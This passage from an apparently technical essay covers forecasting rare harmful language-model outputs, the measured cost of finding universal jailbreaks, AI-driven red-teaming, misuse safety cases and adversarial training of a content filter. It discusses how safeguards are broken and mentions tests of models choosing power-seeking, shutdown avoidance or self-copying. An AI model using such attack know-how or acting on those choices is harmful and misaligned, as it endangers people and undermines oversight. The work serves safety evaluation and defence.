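Since so much depends on the wording, a developer needs to know how elicitation probabilities vary across all the inputs that users might send. If a share s of the test inputs exceeds some level, the probability that at least one of n new inputs exceeds it is

1 − (1 − s)^n

Angell and colleagues tested this on their 7,725 rewordings by using a random 30% to predict the worst case in the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because rewordings of the same request would have landed on both sides of the split. The formula also has no data above the highest value in the test, where s is zero, and that region matters most when real use involves many more inputs.

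*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a paper mainly from Anthropic, extends the estimate into this region. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability exceeded by one input in n, so that the top 1% of inputs are above Q(100) and the top 0.1% are above Q(1,000). The highest probability among n randomly drawn inputs is usually near Q(n). The task is to estimate Q(n) when n is much larger than the number of inputs tested.

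They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher probability gives a higher score. With natural logarithms, a probability of one in a million scores −2.63, 1% scores −1.53 and 50% scores 0.37. The score has no upper limit, so a line drawn through the scores can continue indefinitely without implying a probability above 100%.

Next they take the ten highest scores in the test and pair each with its survival probability, S, the share of inputs that score higher still. In a test of 1,000 inputs, they would put S at about 1/1,001 for the highest score and 10/1,001 for the tenth. (The paper does not give this rule, but Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that it matches the points in its plot.) They then fit a straight line to the ten pairs by ordinary least squares:

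log S = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer inputs reach higher scores. To read off a forecast, let ψ(n) be the score that one input in n exceeds. By definition, S is 1/n at that score, so

−log n = aψ(n) + b

and therefore

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Jones and colleagues print the last line with log n − b, but the line before it implies log n + b, which is what Schwarzer and Niekum give. The error seems to affect only the printed formula, since forecasts made with the wrong sign would have been very inaccurate.

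Undoing the two logarithms turns the score back into a probability:

−log Q(n) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

This is a power law. Each tenfold increase in the number of inputs multiplies −log Q by the same fraction.

This invented example uses a line through two points to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose the top 1% of test inputs have elicitation probabilities above 10^-6, and the top 0.1% above 10^-4. Going from one in 100 to one in 1,000 reduces −log p (in base 10) from 6 to 4, a fall of one third. If −log p keeps falling by a third with every tenfold increase in n, the forecasts are as follows.

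| Number of inputs | −log p (base 10) | Forecast for the worst input |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.35 | 45% |

With the misprinted sign, the figure for 100,000 inputs would be 99.6% instead of 1.7%.

The worst input in a test of 1,000 would have a probability of about 0.01%. If the developer can tolerate 1%, the observed margin is a factor of 100. That is too small, because the search gap for 100,000 inputs is a factor of about 170.

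Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest and lowest values in large samples, gives a reason to expect a straight line. One of its main theorems is that, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distribution, whatever the distribution of the individual values. In the Gumbel family, log S becomes a straight line at high values. Jones and colleagues, who call their procedure the Gumbel-tail method, chose this family by analogy with the training of language models, where more computation lowers the model's error along a power law. Drawing more queries and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimisation, so they thought it might follow a similar law. The analogy motivates the choice but doesn't prove it correct, so the method has to be judged by how well it predicts.

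### Three ways to state the risk

The worst-query risk is the natural measure when someone may find a bad input and reuse it. When the worst input has a 1.7% chance of producing a harmful answer, a person who sends it 100 times has an 81% chance of getting at least one.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the behaviour frequency, which is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level, such as 50%. They find the n at which Q(n) reaches that level and take 1/n as the frequency. In the invented example, about one input in 2.4 billion would produce the behaviour more than half the time.

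Their third measure, the aggregate risk, is the probability of at least one harmful output when each of n inputs produces a single output. If the elicitation probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, it is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Aggregate risk can be high even when the worst-query risk is very low. Suppose 100,000 inputs each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000. The worst-query risk is then 0.001% and no input works reliably, but the chance of at least one harmful output is 63%. If a single harmful output would be a catastrophe, the developer needs to know the aggregate risk. An attacker looking for a dependable method cares more about the other two measures.

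### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main test, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tuned to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries meant to elicit the answer to each question. The researchers removed any query that already contained the answer's key word, and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. They divided the queries into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They then compared each forecast with the highest probability in the matching deployment set.

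As a baseline, they used a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the evaluation set instead of a line to the ten highest. They measured accuracy by the average absolute log error, in base 10, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The table includes results from a second experiment, on misaligned choices.

| What they forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
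|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, harmful instructions | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, harmful instructions | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, harmful instructions | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 1.0 | 4.1 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, and one of 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The Gumbel-tail forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If the 1.7 and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average, and the typical forecast was much better than the average error suggests. The Gumbel-tail method's average error fell from about 2.0 with 100 evaluation queries to about 1.3 with 1,000, while the log-normal method hardly improved.

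Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, and the log-normal method did so 72% of the time. Even moderate underestimates of the highest probabilities cause very large errors in the estimated behaviour frequency, which explains the log-normal method's error of 3.7 on that measure.

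The second experiment tested whether a business customer's instructions to a model could lead it to make misaligned choices. The researchers generated about 100,000 such instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering many industries and tones, and paired them with multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecast errors were very small, partly because many of the probabilities were high, which limited how large the log error could be. A developer would need a forecast when no instruction in the evaluation set had pushed the probability of the misaligned answer above 50%. On those questions, the error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal method. When the researchers averaged the model's answers over sets of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

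They also used the forecasts to plan red-teaming. A red team with a fixed budget could generate many queries with a cheap model or fewer with a better, more expensive one. Choosing by forecast gave the better option in 63% of 223 cases, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

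### What the forecasts depend on

Most of the figures for harmful instructions measure harm only indirectly. Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would write one particular sentence containing the answer, or a key word within that sentence, because this takes less compute than repeated sampling. The model could give the same information in many other sentences, so even an accurate forecast of one sentence's probability can be far below the probability of a harmful answer.

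They checked this in a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, by sampling 100 or more answers to each of 10,000 queries and counting those that contained the key word. The average log error was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst query in real use would be no worse than the worst in the test. When a deployment query produced the key word in more than half of its answers but no test query did, the forecast exceeded 50% three quarters of the time. This is encouraging, but a key word is a rough sign of harm, because a refusal that names a dangerous ingredient would also count. The deployment sets in this experiment were also limited to at most 10,000 queries.

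Estimating probabilities by sampling also causes a problem in the second step, which uses only the highest values. Suppose all 1,000 test inputs have a true elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the developer samples 100 answers to each. By chance, about five inputs will produce two or more harmful answers, so their estimated probabilities will be at least 2%, which is 20 times the true value. The line would then depend partly on these overestimates. Importance sampling could give less noisy estimates, and Angell and colleagues suggest using it here, but they did not run the combined procedure.

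Ten points also leave the slope uncertain by roughly 30%, even if the true tail is exactly a straight line. In the invented example, −log p fell by a third with each tenfold increase in inputs. An error of about 30% in the slope could change that third to a quarter or to 40%. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 inputs would then be anywhere from 0.6% to 3.6%, which may be tolerable. But the number of inputs needed to find one that works half the time would range from about 120 million to a trillion. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts are sensitive to which inputs are in the evaluation set, and list uncertainty estimates as future work.

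They tested extrapolations of at most three orders of magnitude, because checking longer ones would take millions or billions of queries. They expect the method to extend to larger deployments, since these require only a slightly longer line on a logarithmic plot. They may be right, but forecasting from 1,000 inputs to a billion extends the line by six orders of magnitude, based on ten points that span one order of magnitude.

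Schwarzer and Niekum, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, analysed where the forecasting errors come from. Part of the error is noise that affects every model in the same way. The method treats the highest score in a test of 1,000 as a one-in-1,001 event, but on a logarithmic scale it is, on average, rarer than that. Forecasts therefore tend to be too high, which fits the finding that only 34% were underestimates. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that this bias is not a reliable safety margin, because its size depends on the number of points, the length of the extrapolation and the shape of the tail. A developer would do better to make the forecast as accurate as possible and then deliberately add a margin.

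The forecast can also be wrong in either direction if the true tail curves away from the line. The most serious errors occur when real use includes a rare kind of dangerous input that the test did not. The ten highest scores then describe only the ordinary prompts, and if they carry no information about the dangerous ones, no way of drawing the line can fix the forecast.

Schwarzer and Niekum also found large underestimates on real prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they picked to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60. But the direction of the error is hard to predict.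 In a related analysis of one small model, forecasts from 1,000 prompts were too low on average and forecasts from 25,000 were too high, with ten times as many deployment prompts in both cases.

As a remedy, they propose training the model until the forecast fits it. During training, they repeatedly split a set of inputs into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where small language models had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. However, a model could learn to lower its score without becoming safer. Their score covered only the first token of a reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. They checked 8,064 longer replies from a trained model and found no leaks, compared with 388 from the original. They have not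 tried the method on models above 8 billion parameters, and the large improvements came from artificial tasks.

These forecasts all assume that real inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Jones and colleagues suggest building the test from past usage or a small trial release, which seems reasonable for ordinary users of an established product. It is much less reasonable for attackers, who change their approach when an attempt fails, and the experiments deliberately excluded such adaptive attackers. The automated queries were independent attempts from a single set of instructions, so a forecast based on them estimates how bad the worst of many similar attempts would be. It does not put an upper limit on what a new kind of attack could achieve.

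### Searching for failures directly

A developer could avoid extrapolation by searching for failures, for example by optimising prompts or fine-tuning the model until the behaviour appears. Jones and colleagues argue that search also relies on assumptions. It can find failures so rare that they would never occur in practice, and it can miss real ones if it covers the wrong kinds of input or settles on a prompt that is only moderately bad. They recommend weighing these assumptions against those behind extrapolation when deciding whether to release a model.

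The point about failures too rare to occur is persuasive for accidents but weaker for misuse, because an attacker may run the same search and find the same prompt, even if an ordinary user would be unlikely to type it. Schwarzer and Niekum give a different reason to extrapolate. Search works by causing failures on purpose, which could itself be dangerous if the failures are severe.

A single method can also combine search and estimation. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), the forerunner of the forecasting work, used importance sampling on inputs instead of outputs. It estimated what share of randomly generated inputs would lead a model to produce a particular token when the model always picks the most probable one. A search program looks for inputs that produce the token, and the likelihood ratio corrects for how much more often the program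 tries such inputs than random generation would. The paper points out that any red-teaming method can do this search, as long as the researchers can calculate the ratios.

They tested very small models, with one, two or four layers, on eight kinds of input. For each model and kind of input, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to establish each token's true probability, then selected 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for random sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

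Besides importance sampling, researchers tried methods that don't require finding a failure. These methods record the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fit a probability distribution to it and calculate how much of that distribution would produce the rare token. The better of these methods splits the activity on each input into two parts and assumes the parts are independent. Researchers can then combine any first part with any second part, so 65,000 real samples yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was the most accurate, and both approaches did better than random sampling.

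Wu and Hilton still consider the second approach worth pursuing, because importance sampling fails whenever the search does. They give the example of a model that outputs a hash of its input. Finding an input that produces one particular hash is practically impossible, so an estimate based on search would be zero. But anyone who knows how the hash works can treat its output as random and calculate the probability directly. Similarly, a red team could find nothing in a model with a deliberately hidden trigger, even though the failure is still possible.

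The setting was far from real use. The inputs were mostly strings of randomly chosen tokens, and the behaviour was a single token, which a developer could simply filter out. Later work is closer to practice in some respects. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the probabilities of unusual properties of whole texts, although Angell and colleagues describe its experiments as measuring the readability of simple stories. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* introduces a method that needs no access to the model's internals. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a new estimator to Wu and Hilton's setting and suggests using its results in the forecast by Jones and colleagues.

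## Allowing for attackers stronger than the testers

Forecasts based on random inputs don't account for attackers who adapt after each failure, some of whom will be better at this than the testers were. For these attackers, developers usually measure the safety margin by the effort a successful attack takes, in hours, money or queries. Hours are a suitable measure for human experts, and money for automated attacks. Queries matter most when the provider monitors for suspicious accounts, because each failed attempt is another chance to notice the attacker.

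Suppose a red team spends 1,500 hours attacking a system without a success. The rule of three applies to hours as well as trials, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 3/1,500, or one success per 500 hours. If outsiders of equal skill then spend 10,000 hours on the system, they could have up to 20 successes on average. To lower that bound to one, the red team would have needed 30,000 hours without a success, three times as many as the outsiders spend.

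Even if the true rate is far below the bound, outsiders may still be likely to succeed. At one success per 5,000 hours, for example, the red team would find nothing 74% of the time, but the outsiders would have an 86% chance of at least one success.

If the outsiders are twice as effective as the testers, the 20 successes become 40. A few very skilled people can matter as much as a general difference in skill. If 1% of the outside hours come from people 50 times as effective as the testers, and the rest from people as good as the testers, the total rises from 20 to about 30, and the small group accounts for a third of it.

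The calculation changes more when attackers share what they find. Suppose the 10,000 hours come from 1,000 people who spend 10 hours each. If they keep their results to themselves, about 20 of them succeed. But one of them may find and publish a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that gets a model to answer most or all of a set of forbidden questions. The other 999 can then use it, and so can people who would never have looked for one. The important quantity is then the effort needed for the first success, which averages 500 hours.

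All of this assumes that every hour is equally likely to bring a success, which is probably the least realistic part. An attack that takes one person 40 hours of continuous work will never come from people who give up after 10, so the bound may be too pessimistic about casual attackers. It may be too optimistic about patient attackers, who learn from each failure. If outsiders have a method that the red team lacked, the 1,500 hours are no evidence about how well it works.

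### What successful attacks have cost

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, compares how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The earlier system took 10 minutes because a publicly known weakness was enough. The later one required a new attack and took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

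Other systems and topics have improved much less. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the AISI red team, contrasts 5 hours to break safeguards against biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also says models with published weights are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported in 2026 that the team needed about six hours to get past the hacking safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

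AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so each of these times is only an upper bound on the effort required. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack, but gives no measurement. It also points out that getting a model to answer does not necessarily create risk, since the answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

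In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the nonprofit FAR.AI measured effort in money. In July 2026, they tested four leading models against attacks that combined techniques drawn from 67 known ones, using 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

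| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200, if one exists |

These counts are a rare measurement of how much skill helps an attacker. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. Expertise multiplied the success rate by about 12 for Grok and 26 for Gemini. If outsiders had an advantage of that size over the testers in the example above, the bound of 20 successes would rise to between 240 and about 500.

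Even these factors may understate the advantage of a very strong attacker. The experts chose from the same pool of techniques as the random search and, Timm and colleagues found, mostly exploited the same weak points more effectively. An attacker with a new technique, like the one AISI needed for the better-defended system, has an advantage this comparison can't measure.

The $14,200 is a calculated average, not an observed price for breaking the two stronger models. Because the random search found no universal jailbreaks for them, the researchers used the rule of three to get an upper bound on the success rate, then calculated what an attacker would spend on average to find one at that rate. About one in 20 attackers would succeed within the first 17 attacks at the same rate, for roughly $730. The $14,200 is also identical for every model and area in which the random search found nothing,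 including biology for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it seems to reflect the size of the search more than the strength of any one model's safeguards.

The tests left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, and the prices assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore calls the results a floor and warns that they assume a low-effort attacker.

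### When the attackers are AI models

An effort estimate also depends on the date of the test, because attackers can use AI models, which keep improving. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied how an attack's success depends on the difference in ability between attacker and target. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so they would agree to act as attackers, and tested them against 29 target models in more than 600 pairs. Each attacker used up to four automated methods that imitate human red-teamers. For each of 50 harmful requests, they allowed up to 25 attempts and counted a success if any attempt worked, then kept the best method's result.

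They measured ability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. If the attacker scores a and the target scores t, both as fractions, the capability gap is

gap = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t))

A gap of zero means equal scores, and a negative gap means that the target is more capable. For each target, they fitted an S-shaped curve of success against the gap. The median curve is

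success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(0.79 − 1.73 × gap))

To forecast how well human testers will do, Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a person scores 89.8% on MMLU-Pro and kept that score fixed while the targets improved. The table shows the median curve's forecasts.

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted success rate of a human tester |
|---|---|
| 62% | 89% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
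| 99% | 0.7% |

If this is right, a clean result from human testers will become weaker evidence as models improve, because the testers would probably have failed anyway. Their falling success rate also wouldn't show that targets are getting safer against attackers who use strong models themselves. According to the curve, an attacking model that scores 70% succeeds on about 9% of requests against a target that scores 85%, while an attacking model that scores 85% succeeds on 31%. The release of a better open model could therefore more than triple the predicted success rate against the same target. For this reason, Panfilov and colleagues advise developers to retest existing systems whenever a much stronger open model comes out.

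The trend among attackers seems better established than the forecast for humans. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score, and correlated more strongly with its scores on the social-science questions than on the science and engineering ones. The researchers speculate that good attackers rely on persuasion and psychological insight. If so, those skills would also matter when choosing human testers, but the correlation doesn't show what causes the success.

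For target models, the curve fitted to one family of open models also predicted the results for the newest closed models fairly well. But four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores implied, probably because of heavier safety training, and the researchers left them out of the median curve. AISI found almost no relationship between ability and robustness in data from a public competition with human attackers, where a model's score on another science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to developer effort. Its data are more direct evidence about human testers than a curve fitted to automated attackers.

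The forecast is also very sensitive to the target's score near the top of the scale. Raising that score from 95% to 99% cuts the predicted success rate by a factor of about 15, but a few errors in the test's answer key could make those two scores hard to tell apart. Unlike the automated attackers, people learn over months and carry discoveries from one request to the next. Human testing may well get harder, but the curve is weak evidence for how fast.

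A test of computer security at the end of 2026 showed how quickly an effort estimate can become outdated. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, and had predicted that no model released that year would break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, that model succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run cost about $50. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives these median figures for the three OpenAI models tested:

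| Attacking model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | failed every time | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The target was a computer network, so these hours don't estimate how long it takes to get past an AI model's safeguards. The test was also easier than a real intrusion in some ways. Nobody was watching the network for signs of attack, AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, a developer who had tested the network with GPT-5.6 Sol alone would have seen no break-in and had no warning that a model two steps later could break in at low cost.

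### Estimating what the testers missed

A developer can also test the red team by planting failures in the system before the team starts, without telling it what they are. Suppose the developer plants 20 failures and the team finds 16 of them (80%), along with 12 failures that nobody planted. If the team was equally good at finding the real failures, there are 12/0.8 = 15 of them in all, and it missed 3.

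But real failures may be harder to find than planted ones, which tend to be of familiar kinds. If the team finds 80% of planted failures but only 30% of real ones, its 12 real findings imply 40 real failures, 28 of which it missed.

Another way is to have two teams test the same system independently and compare their lists. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population like this, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a later catch. Suppose team A finds 20 failures and team B finds 15, with 10 on both lists. Team B found 10 of team A's 20, so it seems to find about half of all failures. If its 15 findings are half of the total, the total is 30:

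20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams found 25 different failures (20 + 15 − 10), so about 5 remain unseen. With lists this short, the estimate is very rough. If the overlap had been 8 instead of 10, the estimated total would be 37.5 and about 10 failures would be unseen. With an overlap of 12, the estimated total would be 25 and 2 would be unseen.

The more serious problem is that some failures are harder to find than others. Suppose a system has 100 failures, 20 easy and 80 hard, and each team has an 80% chance of finding any easy one and a 5% chance of finding any hard one. Each team then finds about 20 failures, 16 easy and 4 hard. About 13 appear on both lists, nearly all of them easy, so the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 13, or about 31. The teams have found 27 different failures and conclude that about 4 remain, when the true number is 73.

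The overlap is large because both teams found the easy failures, and it contains almost no information about the hard ones. This problem is worse when the teams have the same training or tools, because they tend to miss the same failures. If the teams instead split the topics between them, the overlap is artificially small and the estimate is too high.

Software testers have applied the same ecological statistics to programs called fuzzers, which feed a piece of software large numbers of generated inputs. Marcel Böhme's idea, developed in *STADS* (2018), was to treat each kind of program behaviour as a species and each test input as an observation. The probability that the next input reveals a new species can then be estimated with a formula that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during wartime codebreaking:

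probability of a new species ≈ number of species seen exactly once / number of inputs

If 20,000 inputs have revealed 60 kinds of behaviour that occurred only once, the chance that the next input shows a new kind is about 0.3%. The fewer of these one-off behaviours there are, the closer the search probably is to having found everything this fuzzer can reach. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if no input has caused an error so far, the same estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next one will, because an error would be a new kind of behaviour. Related formulas predict how many new kinds a longer search would find.

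The bound is fairly loose for rare failures. With 20,000 inputs and no errors, the rule of three gives 0.015%, a twentieth of the 0.3%. *STADS* also cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error is below 1/n. With 20,000 inputs, this guarantees only a typical error below about 0.7 percentage points, more than twice the estimate. Actual errors are usually much smaller. The species count is more useful for deciding whether to continue a search.

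Applying the method to a red team requires further assumptions. A fuzzer can draw its inputs at random from a fixed source, while a red team follows up promising leads and may record twenty versions of the same failure. Someone has to decide which findings count as the same species, and the estimate depends on that decision. Timm and colleagues handled a similar problem in one of their cost calculations by giving less weight to successful attacks that shared most of their techniques.

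None of these counts bounds the severity of unseen failures. An estimate of five unseen failures is the same whether all five are embarrassing or one is a working weapon recipe, so it can't be used to tell whether the search gap is larger than the observed margin. The unseen failures may also be worse than the ones found, because developers put their strongest safeguards on the most dangerous topics, which makes failures there harder to find. This is why biological misuse took AISI's experts hours and other topics took minutes.

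### From attack effort to expected harm

The hours an attack takes matter to the release decision only if they discourage or delay people who would cause harm. One way to make that connection is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes cases based on inability, which argue that the model couldn't help a malicious user even without safeguards, from cases based on mitigations, which a developer needs once the model has the dangerous capability.

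AISI published principles for evaluating misuse safeguards in February 2025. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) turns the five steps in those principles into a worked procedure for a hypothetical developer. The developer states which attackers and harms the safeguards must address, describes the safeguards, collects and assesses evidence about them, and sets out the argument.

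The evidence comes from a red team that tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. The developer plots how many requests each member fulfils against the time that member spends getting past the safeguards. Account bans would interrupt this work, so testers keep their accounts and the developer adds the time they would have lost to a ban, which a separate team measures. The developer then combines the curves into a single estimate and extends it beyond the hours tested.

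To turn this into harm, Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model:

expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of serious attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. Experts estimate most of these. Safeguards change only p(t), by making each stage of an attempt take longer. If an attacker without obstacles makes Q requests per week, r requests take r/Q weeks. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes a further E(r) weeks, then

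p with safeguards (r/Q + E(r)) = p without safeguards (r/Q)

The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later, and some will have given up by then. The uplift is the expected harm with the protected model minus the expected harm if nobody had released it. (The paper's printed formula for harm without the model uses the success curve for the unprotected model, which appears to be a misprint.)

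Suppose, for example, that there are 50 attempts a year, each attacker who finishes the work has a 5% chance of success, and a success causes $100 million of damage.

| Situation | Time to finish | Attackers who persist | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 50 weeks | 2% | $5 million |
| Unprotected model | 10 weeks | 40% | $100 million |
| Protected model | 25 weeks | 10% | $25 million |

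The unprotected model adds $95 million a year in expected harm and the protected one adds $20 million. If the developer's threshold is $30 million of added harm, the protected model passes. But suppose real attackers are better than the red team and need 5 extra weeks instead of 15. If 30% of them are willing to spend 15 weeks in total, the expected harm is $75 million and the uplift is $70 million, more than twice the threshold. If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak that removes the extra time, the uplift returns to $95 million.

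Clymer and colleagues reduce the risk of underestimating attackers by limiting the threat model to novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. They also require the red team to be more competent on average than these novices, with comparable resources and large payments for success. This makes the testers stronger than the attackers by design, but organised groups and states require a separate argument.

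Current measurements don't establish a comfortable margin even against such novices. The paper counts only efforts of more than two weeks as serious attempts. An expert who needs 7 hours to find a universal jailbreak adds less than a tenth to two 40-hour weeks of work, and can then reuse the jailbreak for every request. The case therefore depends on novices taking far longer than experts, or on bans and repairs that stop them from using what they find. The leaderboard's lower bound of $14,200 is also less than half of the novice's $30,000 budget, so a clean result in that test would not show that a novice can't afford to find a universal jailbreak.

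Novices can also use jailbreaks that more skilled people have published. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep working after release, searching the internet for new jailbreaks and buying any that a novice could afford on black markets. If the estimated risk is on track to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

The paper checks whether responding within a month is fast enough by simulating a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. The risk rose quickly and eventually levelled off at a higher level, but it took three months to cross the threshold. That result comes from illustrative inputs and assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't prompt more people to try, which seems optimistic. A response within a month would be too late for a harm that takes only a few days or a handful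 of requests, and the paper leaves such cases as an open problem.

Clymer and colleagues describe the uplift model as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. A developer can make each input pessimistic, but multiplying several pessimistic estimates could make almost any system look unacceptable. They worry that evaluations of this kind would raise false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily, and they leave it to future work to make such evaluations reliable without so much caution.

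## Setting a filter's strictness against the quality of its output

Making a system more cautious usually makes it less useful, so a developer who sets a safety margin needs to measure both effects on the same system. In an early example from 2022, Redwood Research did this with its injury filter. The story generator had 2.7 billion parameters and the filter 304 million, which is tiny by current standards, so the measurements don't describe any filter in use today. The procedure still applies to any filter with an adjustable threshold.

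The generator read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. The filter had to block any sentence that introduced an injury to a person or animal, or revealed that an existing injury was worse than it had seemed. Illness, death and anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counted as injuries. Ziegler and colleagues chose this task because people can recognise an injury without special training, and a small model can learn to do so fairly well.

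### Training the filter

The researchers first collected 166,210 examples, most of them a three-sentence prompt with the generator's continuation. Contractors labelled each example as injurious, not injurious or unsure. Injuries are rare in ordinary fan fiction, so the researchers searched for passages likely to contain them. One rule picked out passages with the word "sliced" near a weapon such as a sword, unless they also mentioned food. About 10% of the examples were injurious. The filter learned from these labels to estimate the probability, from 0% to 100%, that a continuation contained an injury. The researchers counted "unsure" as injurious in training to make the filter cautious.

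They then used adversarial training, which means attacking a model and training it on the attacks that work. In the first of three rounds, contractors wrote passages that described injuries but that the filter scored below 5%. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these attacks to produce more. In the third, contractors rewrote passages describing injuries with a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the score. When a contractor clicked a word, the tool suggested replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score.

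The rounds produced 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 new examples, and the researchers trained a new version of the filter after each round. They removed an ordinary example for every one they added, so all four versions learned from the same number of examples, and any difference between them should come from the kind of data.

### Choosing the threshold

The filtered system worked by resampling. The generator wrote a sentence, the filter scored it, and if the score was above the threshold, the generator tried again, up to 100 times.

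To measure quality, raters read a prompt with two continuations, one filtered and one unfiltered, and chose the better one. The preference rate is the share of comparisons that the filtered text won, counting a tie as half a win, so a rate of 50% means that filtering did not reduce quality by this measure. If the filter blocked all 100 attempts, the filtered system lost the comparison.

Asking raters to make new comparisons for every possible threshold would have been slow, so the researchers built a set of comparisons that they could reuse. For each prompt, raters compared between 4 and 100 pairs of unfiltered continuations. The researchers could then check, for any threshold, which of these continuations the filter would have accepted and how often those had won. They chose the lowest threshold at which the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the preference rate stayed above 48%.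 (An appendix attributes the same thresholds to a limit on how far filtering could shift the generator's output, so the paper isn't entirely consistent about the rule.)

The resulting thresholds were between 0.17% and 0.21%, at least 24 times stricter than the 5% that contractors had to beat in the training rounds. The researchers then tested each version on 5,000 prompts, using new raters' comparisons, and measured its errors on fresh text. Each row of the table adds one kind of attack to the training data of the row above.

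| Training data | Threshold | Preference rate | Harmless text blocked | Injuries missed, of 2,447 |
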